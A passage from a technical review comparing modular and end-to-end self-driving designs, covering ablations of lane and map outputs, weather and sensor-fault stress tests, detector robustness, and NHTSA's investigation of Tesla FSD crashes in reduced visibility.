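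MTR+MPC divides the work most like a conventional pipeline. A network predicts where other vehicles will go, and an optimiser then computes the steering and acceleration. It completed 89.8% of the route on average but had an infraction score of only 0.20, because its optimiser did not include all the traffic rules. Its prediction network had also been trained on Waymo's recordings of real driving, which adds a distribution shift. The low score is weak evidence about lane models, because MTR+MPC got the lanes from the map.

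Some individual scenarios come closer to testing unfamiliar roads. At one type of roadworks, PDM-Lite scored 41.1, MTR+MPC 33.1 and TF++ 12.4. At roadworks on a two-way road, TF++ led with 27.2, compared with 18.1 and 1.6 for the other two. In scenarios where the car loses control on a poor road surface and has to return to its lane, TF++ scored 89.9 and PDM-Lite 62.5, but this tests recovery from a skid, not lane detection in rain. The 42-route set in this benchmark includes many combinations of weather and daylight, but Atasever and colleagues report scores by route set and scenario, not by weather.

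PDM-Lite and PlanT 2.0 are the most closely matched pair in the benchmark. Both receive the true state of the simulator, and PlanT 2.0 uses controllers adapted from PDM-Lite, but PDM-Lite plans by rules and PlanT 2.0 plans with a trained network. Their average scores of 72.0 and 75.1 suggest that the choice between rules and learning matters little when the description of the road is correct. Neither planner had to cope with the errors that snow or worn roads may introduce into that description.

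## Tests that add or remove explicit road descriptions

PDM-Lite and PlanT 2.0 plan differently, but both receive a perfect description of the road, so comparing them can't show whether the description itself makes driving more robust. To test that, researchers can add or remove a system's lane, map or depth output while keeping its sensors, training data and the rest of its network the same. Such an ablation avoids the main problem with comparing whole systems, which is that the winner may have had a better sensor or a map. comma.ai's removal of lane lines from openpilot came close to an ablation, but the same release changed several other things.

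An ablation measures robustness only if researchers repeat it in each condition. If S is the share of routes completed, the gain from the description in condition c is

G(c) = S(c, with) − S(c, without)

Suppose a lane output raises the share from 80% to 85% in clear weather and from 60% to 75% in rain (invented figures). Rain then lowers the share by 10 points instead of 20. If the output added 5 points in both conditions, driving would improve, but rain would still lower the share by 20 points.

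Retraining a network without an input is a fairer test of that input's value than switching it off after training. Switching off an input that the network has learned to use can make the input look more valuable than it is, as with the lidar data in the combined version of MapTR.

### Adding a description of the scene

Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, trained policies to drive a car through city streets and a dirt bike along rough trails in *Grand Theft Auto V*. Every policy received the camera image. Some also received intermediate representations, such as each pixel's distance, class (road, sidewalk, terrain and so on) and motion. The policies learned to steer by imitating the game's autopilot over 100,000 frames (about three and a half hours), while a conventional controller held the speed constant. The test routes averaged 250 metres and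 lay outside the training areas.

Perfect representations from the game engine roughly doubled the success rate on both tasks. Pixel classes and distances helped most. The trail result is relevant to unmarked roads because it shows that an explicit description can help where there are no painted lines.

A real car cannot get these representations from a game engine, so Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to predict them from the image. The predictions were imperfect but still improved the driving. As a control, they trained a network of the same structure without labels for the representations, and it needed about ten times as much data to match the version with predictions. On routes included in the training data, all versions succeeded at least 94% of the time. The representations therefore helped the policies drive in new places, since even the control could drive the familiar routes.

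However, the labels gave the network extra information about every image, so the experiment cannot separate the value of an explicit description from the value of more supervision. It also did not test a lane model, and it provides little evidence about unfamiliar weather because the training already covered a range of weather and times of day.

In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018) compared policies that received the camera image with policies that received only a mask from a separate network, which marked each pixel as road or not road. For each input, one policy output steering and throttle commands, and another output two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres ahead. All the policies learned from simulated driving in CARLA's Town 1 on a clear day. The tests covered 25 routes in each combination of old or new town and old or new weather.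 The new weather was a cloudy day after rain.

Neither image policy completed any routes in the new weather. The policy that turned the mask into waypoints did best in every combination. Output format also mattered. The image policy with waypoints succeeded about twice as often as the one with direct commands in the new town in clear weather. Comparing only the mask policy with waypoints and the image policy with direct commands would have mixed the effects of input and output format.

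The image policies probably failed completely because they had trained in only one kind of weather. The imitation policy in the 2017 CARLA comparison had trained in four kinds and coped well with new weather. When Müller and colleagues trained an image policy in 12 other kinds of weather, it coped to some extent with the unseen weather, though not as well as the mask policy.

The mask policy also had the advantage of a perception network trained on Cityscapes, more than 20,000 labelled photographs from dozens of cities, whereas the image policies had trained only on simulated images. In a separate test, which measured the overlap between predicted and true areas, this network scored 87.4 out of 100 on real photographs. The same kind of network trained in simulation scored 97.5 on simulated images but only 56.7 on real ones. With that network, the masks would have been much less accurate on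 a real road.

Müller and colleagues then tested the policies on a one-fifth-scale truck. The mask policy completed 9 of 11 short runs without data augmentation and all 11 with it, while the best image policy completed 3. The gap between 9 and 3 is 55 percentage points, with a margin of about ±35. They also drove the truck on wet and snowy roads but did not report success rates separately by weather. Since the mask leaves out lane markings, the results support an explicit description of the road surface more than a lane model.

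### Three uses of a lane description

In the mask policy, the planner depended entirely on the explicit description. Jointly trained systems can use a lane or map output in other ways, and each needs its own test. If z stands for the features that a network computes from the images, E(z) for the lane or map, and π for the learned planner, the three uses are

training signal: loss = path error + λ · map error, with path = π(z)

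planner input: path = π(z, E(z))

check on the output: path = K(π(z), E(z))

Map labels used as a training signal influence which features the network learns, but the car can drive with the map output switched off. A map used as an input affects every path the planner produces. A map used as a check lets a program correct or reject a path afterwards.

Some ablations change two factors at once. *DriveFoundry* (2026) adds perception and other modules one after another while keeping the backbone, data and path decoder fixed. Each new module adds a training objective and is also used during driving, so a gain could come from either.

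UniAD combines several of these uses, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point. It converts images from several cameras into a grid of features representing the scene from above (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*). Separate modules track other road users, map lanes and drivable areas, predict how traffic will move, and predict which parts of the grid will be occupied. The planner uses the grid and a summary from the module that predicts traffic movement, so map information reaches it only through that module.

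Hu and colleagues tested UniAD open-loop on nuScenes. With the planner alone, the average path error was 1.13 metres and the collision rate was 0.77%. With all the modules, these fell to 1.00 metre and 0.43%. No version added only the map, so its share of the improvement is unknown. In the closest comparison, adding the map to tracking reduced the error in predicting other vehicles' movement from 0.751 to 0.736 metres, or 2%.

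### Map labels as a training signal

In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) rewired UniAD to find which connections and tasks its planner needed. They first corrected the scoring software, which had ignored the direction the car was facing and used a coarse grid. These flaws had produced false collisions 0.38% of the time even for the human driver's recorded path, and the corrections removed them. They also added an off-lane rate, which counts predicted points that fall in a different lane from the human driver's.

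The off-lane rate matters because path error can barely measure how well a planner follows the road. AD-MLP, a planner that receives the car's own motion but no camera images, had the same average path error as PARA-Drive, 0.56 metres. But its off-lane rate was 2.45%, compared with PARA-Drive's 0.83%. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) similarly found that a planner using only the car's own motion matched leading systems on path error and collisions.

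Weng and colleagues then removed one training task at a time from a version whose planner received the feature grid but no direct output from the other modules.

| Task removed from training | Path error | Collisions | Off the road | Off the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 m | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| Mapping | 0.53 m | 0.16% | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| Occupancy prediction | 0.82 m | 0.64% | 4.19% | 4.43% |
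| Movement prediction | 0.86 m | 0.60% | 4.05% | 4.49% |

Without map labels, the off-lane rate was two and a half times as high, although path error and collisions fell slightly. A developer who measured only those last two would have concluded that the labels were useless. But removing either of the other tasks raised the off-lane rate even more, so the network also learned where the road was from those tasks.

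This benefit may depend on the network's design. When Hu and colleagues trained all the tasks with separate outputs, the planner did worse than when trained alone, with a path error of 1.15 metres and a collision rate of 0.94%. But they used the older scoring and did not measure lane errors.

A trained PARA-Drive can run with its map output switched off, so while driving it is a learned policy in the sense used here, even though it was trained with map labels. Switching off both the map output and the other prediction modules makes it almost three times as fast as UniAD.

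### The map as an input to the planner

Weng and colleagues tested the map as an input by giving it to the planner in two forms, as a drawn map that a person can inspect and as the internal features from which the network produces that map.

| Planner's input | Path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature grid and movement features | 0.53 m | 0.13% |
| The same, plus the drawn map | 0.56 m | 0.12% |
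| The same, plus map features | 0.58 m | 0.20% |
| Map features only | 0.58 m | 0.20% |
| Drawn map only | 1.59 m | 1.22% |
| No scene information | 4.66 m | 5.88% |

Every version also received a driving command such as "turn left". Adding the map to the feature grid made little difference, probably because the grid already contained most of the same information. The map features were almost sufficient without the grid, but the drawn map was much worse.

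Part of the reason may be that the drawn map shows no other traffic, so the planner lacks information about when to brake. The map features may include traffic information, since the network computes them from the whole grid. The good result with map features is therefore weak evidence for an explicit lane model. It fits the concern that a description simple enough to inspect can leave out something the planner needs.

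Other ablations found both small and large effects. *MAP* (2025) found that disabling several perception modules of an existing system barely changed its scores, and suggests that the system may have used the modules' outputs poorly. A negligible effect can mean that the information is useless, that the network already gets it elsewhere, or that the planner never learned to use it.

*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the success rate fell from 95% to 88% without map input. Halving the training data had a similar effect, lowering the rate to 89%. With a coarser map, at 40 centimetres per pixel, the rate was 90%. These averages do not show whether the map mattered more in bad weather.

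### The map as a check on the output

In UniAD's final step, an optimiser searches for a path that stays close to the planner's proposal but avoids areas that the network predicts other road users will occupy. In Hu and colleagues' test, this reduced the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%, but increased the path error one second ahead from 0.44 to 0.54 metres.

Weng and colleagues found the opposite effect on collisions. When they removed the optimiser, UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.16% and its path error from 0.83 to 0.74 metres. They report that the optimiser often produced zigzag paths near several objects. The reason for the disagreement is uncertain because the two teams scored collisions differently, and Weng and colleagues had retrained UniAD after fixing a software error.

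Both experiments tested a check on occupied space. A lane check could work in a similar way, by choosing the sideways position x that minimises

a · (x − x_path)² + b · (x − x_lane)²

where x_path is the planner's position, x_lane the middle of the detected lane, and a and b are weights. The best x is the weighted average of the two positions. If the weights are equal and the planner is right, but a tar seam has moved the detected lane by 0.87 metres, the check pulls the car 0.43 metres off its correct path. A program that rejects paths outright would avoid this error but might stop the car unnecessarily. Neither result for UniAD can settle whether a lane check would do more good than harm in snow.

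Weng and colleagues tested PARA-Drive only in open loop, meaning its plans never controlled the car. They acknowledge this limit, and *DriveTransformer* (2025) objects that such tests cannot measure actual planning ability. PARA-Drive's results don't establish that developers can remove some modules while preserving closed-loop performance, although *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites the paper in arguing that they can. PARA-Drive's planner strayed out of the lane more often without map labels, and in closed-loop driving those errors could build up.

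### Driving without map labels

Several recent systems still use map labels. *UniTeD* (2026), for example, trains detection, movement prediction, mapping and planning with one combined loss. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that UAD, which instead trains without manual 3D labels, outperformed UniAD and VAD, two systems with explicit map outputs. UAD's collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43%, compared with UniAD's 0.71%. On CARLA's Town05 Long routes, its driving score was 41 points higher than VAD's.

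The closed-loop result is stronger evidence than the open-loop one, since a model can score well in open-loop tests even without camera input. But UAD also has a different architecture from UniAD and VAD, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. These scores are averages over whole sets of recordings or routes and do not separate rain from dry weather or new regions from familiar ones. Retraining UAD with map labels and testing both versions in new weather would be more informative.

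### How many examples each design needs

Zhou and colleagues' control needed ten times as much data as the version with predicted representations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue on theoretical grounds that when failures must be very rare, an end-to-end system can need exponentially more examples than one divided into meaningful parts.

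Their argument starts with testing. A system that fails in a share ε of situations fails once in every 1/ε examples on average. Showing that an end-to-end system fails less often than that therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and training it probably takes many more.

In a divided system, however, some accidents require several errors or events at once. To hit another car, for instance, a detector has to miss it while the car is in a dangerous position. If an accident requires all the events z₁ to z_T, then

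P(accident) ≤ cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

where c limits how much more likely each event becomes once the others have occurred. The tester can measure each event separately. If it never occurs in m random examples, its probability is at most 4 · ln(1/δ) / m with confidence 1 − δ.

Testing a whole system to show, with 95% confidence, that it has at most one accident in 100 million situations would take about 1.2 billion examples without a failure. If the accident requires two events and c = 1, the probability of each event only has to be limited to one in 10,000, which takes about 148,000 examples. The advantage grows exponentially with the number of events required.

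Bad weather may invalidate the assumption that c is small. Two hypothetical lane detectors, one using a camera and the other lidar, fail only in heavy snow. Heavy snow appears in one frame in 1,000, and in those frames each detector fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each therefore fails in one frame in 10,000 overall. If their failures were independent across all frames, both would fail in one frame in 100 million, but here both fail in one in 100,000. When one detector fails, it must be snowing heavily, so the other is 1,000 times as likely to fail as usual.

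The argument also fits obstacles better than lanes, because a missed car matters only if it is in the way, while a self-driving car must always know where its lane is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reasonably assume that a detector is no more likely to miss a car in a dangerous position than one elsewhere, because dangerous cars are close and easier to detect.

They also assume that the system almost never fails while all its parts work properly, and give a tyre explosion as an example. Other such failures may happen on unfamiliar roads, for example at roadworks with two sets of lines. To show that these failures are as rare as one in 100 million, the tester would again need over a billion examples.

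Driving recordings are easy to collect. At 20 frames a second, 1.2 billion frames are about 16,700 hours, less than half of the 37,000 hours in comma.ai's 2025 training list. But successive frames are almost identical, so they count as far fewer independent examples. The calculation also assumes that the examples come from the conditions in which the car will drive, and for either design, thousands of clear days can't replace recordings of snow.

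Later theory suggests that the gap need not be exponential. This theory concerns programs that repeat a learned step, as language models do, so it applies to driving only by analogy. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that, with labels for every step, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps. Without those labels, it grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, so five steps might take about five times as many examples as one. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a case in which learning to produce the final answer takes no examples but the individual step is hard to learn. However, according to *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), learning from final answers alone can require far more computation, even for simple models.

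Pretraining, in which a network learns general features before it learns to drive, could also reduce the amount of driving data needed. *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models* (2026) describes Drive-JEPA, which learns features for planning from large amounts of video. In *Visual Point Cloud Forecasting enables Scalable Autonomous Driving* (2023), pretraining a network to predict future lidar measurements from camera images improved every part of UniAD, including its map and its planner, so pretraining can help explicit road descriptions as well as learned policies. It does not reduce the number of examples needed to verify a very low failure rate, because that number depends on how rare the failures are.

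## Stress tests that change one condition at a time

Pretraining may also help a learned policy drive in conditions missing from its driving data. Two studies from 2026 compare policies with and without pretrained image features while changing the light, season or weather, and several other studies add artificial weather or sensor faults. These studies show which changes hurt learned policies most, but they can't be used to rank the two designs because none of them puts a modular pipeline through the same test.

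### Counting the changes

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, describe a driving environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). A k-factor shift is a test environment that differs from the training environment in exactly k of these factors. If a policy trained in several environments, the closest one counts:

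k = min over training environments e of Σᵢ [eᵢ ≠ e′ᵢ]

Here e′ is the test environment, and the bracket is 1 if factor i differs and 0 if it matches. For a policy trained on dry rural roads on summer days, a rural summer night is a one-factor shift, and an urban summer night is a two-factor shift. If the policy had also trained on urban roads by day, the urban night would be a one-factor shift.

The policies drove in VISTA, a simulator that builds scenes from recordings of real drives and adjusts the view as the simulated car moves, much as comma.ai's simulators do. Each run lasted up to 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or 6.7 seconds, and succeeded if it wasn't ended early by a failure such as a collision or leaving the road. The car in the earlier drift example took 8.6 seconds to reach the edge of its lane, so it would have passed every run on a straight road. A high success rate in this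 test therefore shows only that a policy does not fail quickly, not that it can keep its lane.

### Better image features, better driving

In the main comparison, every policy learned from 14 recordings of dry rural roads on summer days. Some learned directly from pixels, using either a convolutional network, which searches the whole image for the same small patterns, or a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. Others used a vision transformer on top of foundation-model features, which are lists of numbers that a large pretrained network (DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2) produces for each patch. The pretrained network's weights stayed frozen while the policy learned to steer. DINO was pretrained on images alone, and CLIP and BLIP-2 on images and text.

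| Policy | Mean success under shift | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| Transformer with DINO | 84.0% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer with CLIP | 86.4% | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
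| Transformer with BLIP-2 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

The convolutional network and the plain transformer both scored 100% in the training environment. A single change lowered the convolutional network's score by 59 points, and further changes lowered it hardly any more.

Pretrained features raised the transformer's mean success by 27 to 31 points. By comparison, Mallak and Maalouf report average losses of about 31% for a change from rural to urban roads, 31% from day to night, 10% from cars to animals and 7% from dry weather to moderate rain. The choice of image features therefore made about as much difference as darkness and far more than rain. If a lane-based pipeline and a learned policy use different image features, any difference in their results may be due more to the features than to the lane model.

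The pretrained networks had an advantage that k does not measure. They had learned from huge image collections, which almost certainly included snow and streets at night. The part of the policy that encodes the image had therefore probably been trained on those conditions, although the part that steers had not.

The most successful features, from BLIP-2, are also too slow for a car. They take almost 2.4 seconds per image, and a car at 72 kilometres an hour travels 47 metres in that time. A simulator can be paused while the features are computed. DINO provides most of the gain and can process about 25 images a second.

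Giving the plain transformer 16 consecutive frames instead of one lowered its mean success from 57.2% to 49.2%. The single-frame policy succeeded more often both before a first change (100% versus 61.0%) and after it (63.3% versus 60.5%). Mallak and Maalouf call the multi-frame policies more resilient to a first change, since the 16-frame policy's success fell by only 0.5 percentage points.

### What the single-factor losses measure

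The averages combine very different results. Across 15 shifted environments, the BLIP-2 policy's success ranged from 99.3% on rural spring roads with animals to 60.6% on urban roads on dry summer days. On urban roads, it did much better in rain (80.7%) and at night (84.8%) than in dry daylight. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may restore useful edges at night, but this would not explain why the policy also did better in rain. A more likely explanation is that the environments come from different recordings, so the streets and bends change along with the weather.

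The choice of environments also explains why changing three factors can look easier than changing two. Only three of the 15 environments differ from the training environment in three factors, and none of these is an urban road in dry daylight.

The evidence for the 7% loss in rain is especially limited. Rain occurs only on urban roads in the 15 environments, so a policy trained only on rural roads always faces a new scene as well as rain. In the published table, only one BLIP-2 policy, which had also trained on urban roads, faces rain as the single change. It succeeded in 93.1% of cases, which matches the reported loss. The 7% figure probably describes only this policy, which has very good features, and a convolutional network might lose much more.

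The advice on training data also needs careful reading. With five recordings each, a policy trained in winter snow scored 98.0% after one change, while one trained in summer scored 65.5%. But only one of the listed environments is a single change away from the snowy one, and it merely replaces cars with animals. Across all shifted environments, the summer policy scored slightly higher, at 52.4% versus 50.9%.

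The paper also reports a gain of 11.8 points from using 14 recordings instead of five, but the five came from spring and the 14 from summer. When both sets come from summer, the gain is 4.8 points. Variety could help more than quantity. Adding rural night recordings to the BLIP-2 policy's training raised its daytime success rate on dry urban roads from 60.6% to 70.1%.

### The same road with a different appearance

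*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals with changing roads by redrawing the same scenes. Its benchmark, navdream, starts with 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM, a collection of recorded city driving. An image generator called Flux redraws each camera image in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, light dust, dusk, motion blur and the look of an old photograph. The road layout, the other vehicles and the human driver's path should stay the same.

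If A is a scene's appearance and G its geometry, then

P(A, G) = P(A | G) · P(G)

A test on rainy recordings from another city changes both terms on the right, whereas navdream changes only the first.

Wang and colleagues tested three end-to-end planners. LTF predicts one path, DiffusionDrive adds random noise to 20 typical paths and refines them to fit the scene, and GTRS-Dense picks the best path from a large fixed set. Each planner had a standard version, a version also trained on five of the styles, and a version with frozen features from DINOv3, a later DINO model. The frozen version was not trained on any of the styles. The table gives scores out of 100 on the original images and on the five styles that no version had trained on.

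| Planner | Standard | Trained with extra styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

The standard planners lost 6% to 10% of their scores, those trained with extra styles lost 3% to 5%, and those with frozen features lost 1% or less. The overall score combines collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort with a component that measures whether the path stays on the drivable area. That component fell from 92.4 to 87.5 for standard LTF but only from 94.0 to 93.6 for the version with frozen features, so the better features did help the planner find the road.

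Pretraining alone does not explain the result. In an ablation, LTF used a smaller DINOv3 network that either stayed frozen or kept learning during driving training. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images. In the new styles, the frozen version fell to 84.5 and the version that kept learning fell to 79.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that further training lets the network specialise in textures peculiar to the driving data. Openpilot's developers also froze their vision network, but they did so to stop the policy from exploiting distortions in the simulator.

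Frozen features helped less with difficult situations than with changes in appearance. On navhard, a set of harder scenes, they raised LTF's score from 25.2 to 30.4, but training with extra styles raised it almost as much, to 30.2. GTRS-Dense scored 46.7 with frozen features and 46.8 with extra styles. Only DiffusionDrive gained clearly more from frozen features (33.1 against 29.5). The BLIP-2 policy's 60.6% on dry urban roads fits this pattern, because good features can make a wet road look more like a dry one, but a policy does not learn from them how to drive on an unfamiliar layout.

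The scores are limited evidence about weather. Only three of the ten styles are weather (rain, snow and dust), so the average over five test styles also includes changes in light or image quality. No style covers darkness or fog. The test is also open-loop, so it cannot show whether a planner would recover from its errors.

### Collision rates in artificial snow, rain and fog

Open-loop results are even harder to interpret when they count only collisions. *DIVER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an end-to-end planner that uses reinforcement learning to propose more varied paths than imitation alone would produce. The planner receives map elements the network predicts, so it does use an explicit description of the road. The paper compares it with similar planners on nuScenes-C, which adds artificial weather to nuScenes recordings. The table gives the collision rate three seconds ahead.

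| Planner | Clean images | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.18% | 0.50% | 0.55% | 0.58% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16% | 0.39% | 0.35% | 0.30% |
| MomAD | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.32% |
| DIVER | 0.15% | 0.25% | 0.27% | 0.25% |

DIVER has the lowest rate in every column, but MomAD's rate rises least, by about 40%. DIVER's rises by 67% to 80%, and SparseDrive's roughly triples. The planners ran on the same recorded scenes with and without the artificial weather, so the altered images probably caused the increases.

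The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames, so DIVER's increase from 0.15% to 0.25% in snow means only about six more colliding paths. Several of those could come from the same drive, since the set covers only 150 drives.

The collision rates also miss most failures to stay on the road, because a path that crosses the edge line without hitting another vehicle counts as safe. A planner may also score well by using information that snow cannot affect, such as the car's own motion, as AD-MLP did.

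A method with a low collision rate in one test can still fail most routes in another. DIVER's collision rate on nuScenes is well below 1%, but in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA routes, the version built on SparseDrive successfully completed 21.6% of routes, compared with 16.7% for SparseDrive itself. The scenes and training differ between the two benchmarks, so the collision and completion rates are not directly comparable.

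### Driving with damaged sensor data

In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) let errors build up as their planners drove 36 CARLA routes with a simulated sensor fault that lasted the whole way. Camera faults included mud on the lens, glare, low light and a snow-like loss of signal. Lidar faults included a missing sector and false echoes from dust.

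VG-SAF, a planner tested by its own developers, estimates how reliable each part of the camera and lidar data is and gives damaged parts less weight before it plans a path. With a faulty camera, its driving score was 42.6, compared with 32.1 for TransFuser, an established planner that also combines the two sensors. With a faulty lidar, the scores were 44.9 and 36.4, and with both sensors faulty, they were 38.2 and 24.5.

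The paper reports no scores for driving without faults, so readers cannot calculate how much performance each planner lost. VG-SAF may be more robust, or it may drive better in general. Its training also included the same kinds of fault, although the tests used new routes and some of the faults were more severe.

A second sensor helped only if the planner combined the data well. With a faulty camera and a working lidar, a planner that weighted both sensors equally scored 14.7, while a planner with only the faulty camera scored 18.4. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs (about 6 points), but the lidar clearly did not make up for the faulty camera.

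VG-SAF's reliability estimate could also help detect degradation. In tests with severe faults, the estimated unreliability rose to at least 3.2 times its normal level for 12 of 13 fault types, including about 7 times for low light, but barely changed for a colour shift. When a sensor lost its entire signal, the planner could no longer separate reliable data from unreliable data, so Tao and colleagues recommend adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback.

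*E2ETrADS* describes another end-to-end system, which committed fewer infractions and kept its lane better than TransFuser in CARLA's bad weather. The system learned by imitating an automated driver that adapted to the weather, and its training data already included bad conditions. Its advantage may therefore come from training in such weather rather than from robustness to weather not seen in training.

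### Detectors and modular systems on their own

Most of the comparable evidence for modular pipelines comes from tests of individual parts. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on clear daytime photographs from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in bad weather and at night. For four of the five detectors, the table gives the score out of 100 in clear weather and the share of that score lost in other conditions.

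| Detector | Clear-weather score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLO11m | 68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Every detector did worst at night, which agrees with the VISTA results. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its score, but YOLO11m had a higher absolute score in all four conditions.

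At night, YOLO11m lost 91% of its score for trucks and 78% for buses, but only 22% for cars. The overall score gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, so a small number of vehicles strongly affects it: the night photographs contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 2,000 cars. The change of dataset could also explain some of the loss, because the roads, cameras and vehicles differ along with the weather. A clear-weather test on ACDC's own roads would have separated these effects.

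Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence matched their accuracy. For the YOLO detectors, the average gap stayed below 3 percentage points in every condition. DETR's gap grew from 44 points in clear weather to 58 at night. This measure covers only the objects a network detects. A detector that misses most trucks in the dark can still have accurate confidence values for the few it finds, and the planner would get no warning about the rest.

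None of these detectors steers a car or looks for lanes. To show how each condition affects modular driving, a complete system would have to drive in each one separately. Sánchez-García and colleagues ran their modular system in CARLA in varied weather, but a map supplied the lanes, and the published scores do not separate rain from dry conditions.

Modular pipelines could also use the frozen DINOv3 features that helped learned policies, by feeding them to the lane detector. The gains in VISTA and navdream therefore support using pretrained vision, but they can't show whether a planner should use lanes until someone tests both designs with the same features.

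### Synthetic and recorded weather

All of the driving tests above trade off control against realism. Recordings of bad weather contain real reflections, spray and dirty lenses, but the roads and traffic change along with the weather. Artificial weather can be added while keeping the road the same, but it includes only the effects its designers thought to imitate.

Convincing generated images can hide errors. To create heavy snow, Wang and colleagues prompted the image generator Flux for dense flakes, poor visibility and snow-covered ground. The resulting images might still show faint lane lines or tyre tracks along the original lane, giving the planner clues that real snow might have hidden. The generator might also move a kerb, in which case the planner could lose points for following the road as shown in the image. Wang and colleagues describe such geometric changes as negligible but give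 no measurement of them.

The right way to drive may also change with the weather, but navdream takes the human driver's path and speed from the original recording. GTRS-Dense's progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9 in the new styles, which lowered its overall score, although slower progress might have been good driving in heavy rain. Redrawing an image also doesn't make the road slippery, so a path can score well even if a real car would slide off it.

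Labels such as "rain" and "fog" cover a wide range of severity, as Mallak and Maalouf acknowledge when they call their own categories coarse. A standard model of fog shows how wide this range is. The share of an object's contrast that reaches a camera at distance d is

t = e^(−βd), with β ≈ 3 / V

where V is the visibility. A lane line 40 metres ahead keeps 67% of its contrast if the visibility is 300 metres, 30% if it is 100 metres, and only 9% if it is 50 metres. All three conditions are fog. This could explain why recorded fog cost the object detectors 3% at most, while artificial fog tripled SparseDrive's collision rate. The different tasks could explain it just as well, and neither result comes with a visibility in metres.

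Tao and colleagues note that real lens and sensor faults may differ from simulated ones in texture, duration and position. Mud may dry and fall off, and a wiper may clear the view every second, whereas their simulated faults lasted the whole route. The planner that ranks first on the simulated faults could therefore not be the best choice for a dirty windscreen.

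## Evidence from public roads and test tracks

Public roads expose cars to real glare, fog and dirt, but nobody tests both designs there under the same conditions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver has to supervise, has a detailed public record of failures in such conditions. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether FSD detects in time that its cameras can no longer see well.

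### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had FSD engaged when it entered an area of poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. At the time, the investigation covered an estimated 2.41 million cars.

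By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. On 18 March, NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars equipped with FSD, whether or not they are known to have failed. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also lists six other recent incidents that might be related.

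NHTSA has also narrowed its description of the alleged fault. In 2024, it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026, it described a failure of FSD's degradation detection to detect the system's impaired vision and warn the driver. A car could have this fault even if it followed its lane perfectly through fog.

The fatal crash happened on Interstate 17 in Arizona in November 2023. CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* gives the police account. After two vehicles collided and blocked the left lane, a Toyota stopped so two people could get out and help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of them, a 71-year-old woman. Police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. The glare therefore affected both the system and the person who was supposed to catch its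 mistakes.

### Warnings that came too late

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that common road conditions had impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes like these, and NHTSA found that in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A short calculation shows how early a warning has to come. A driver who needs t seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration a stops from speed v within

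d = v·t + v² / (2a)

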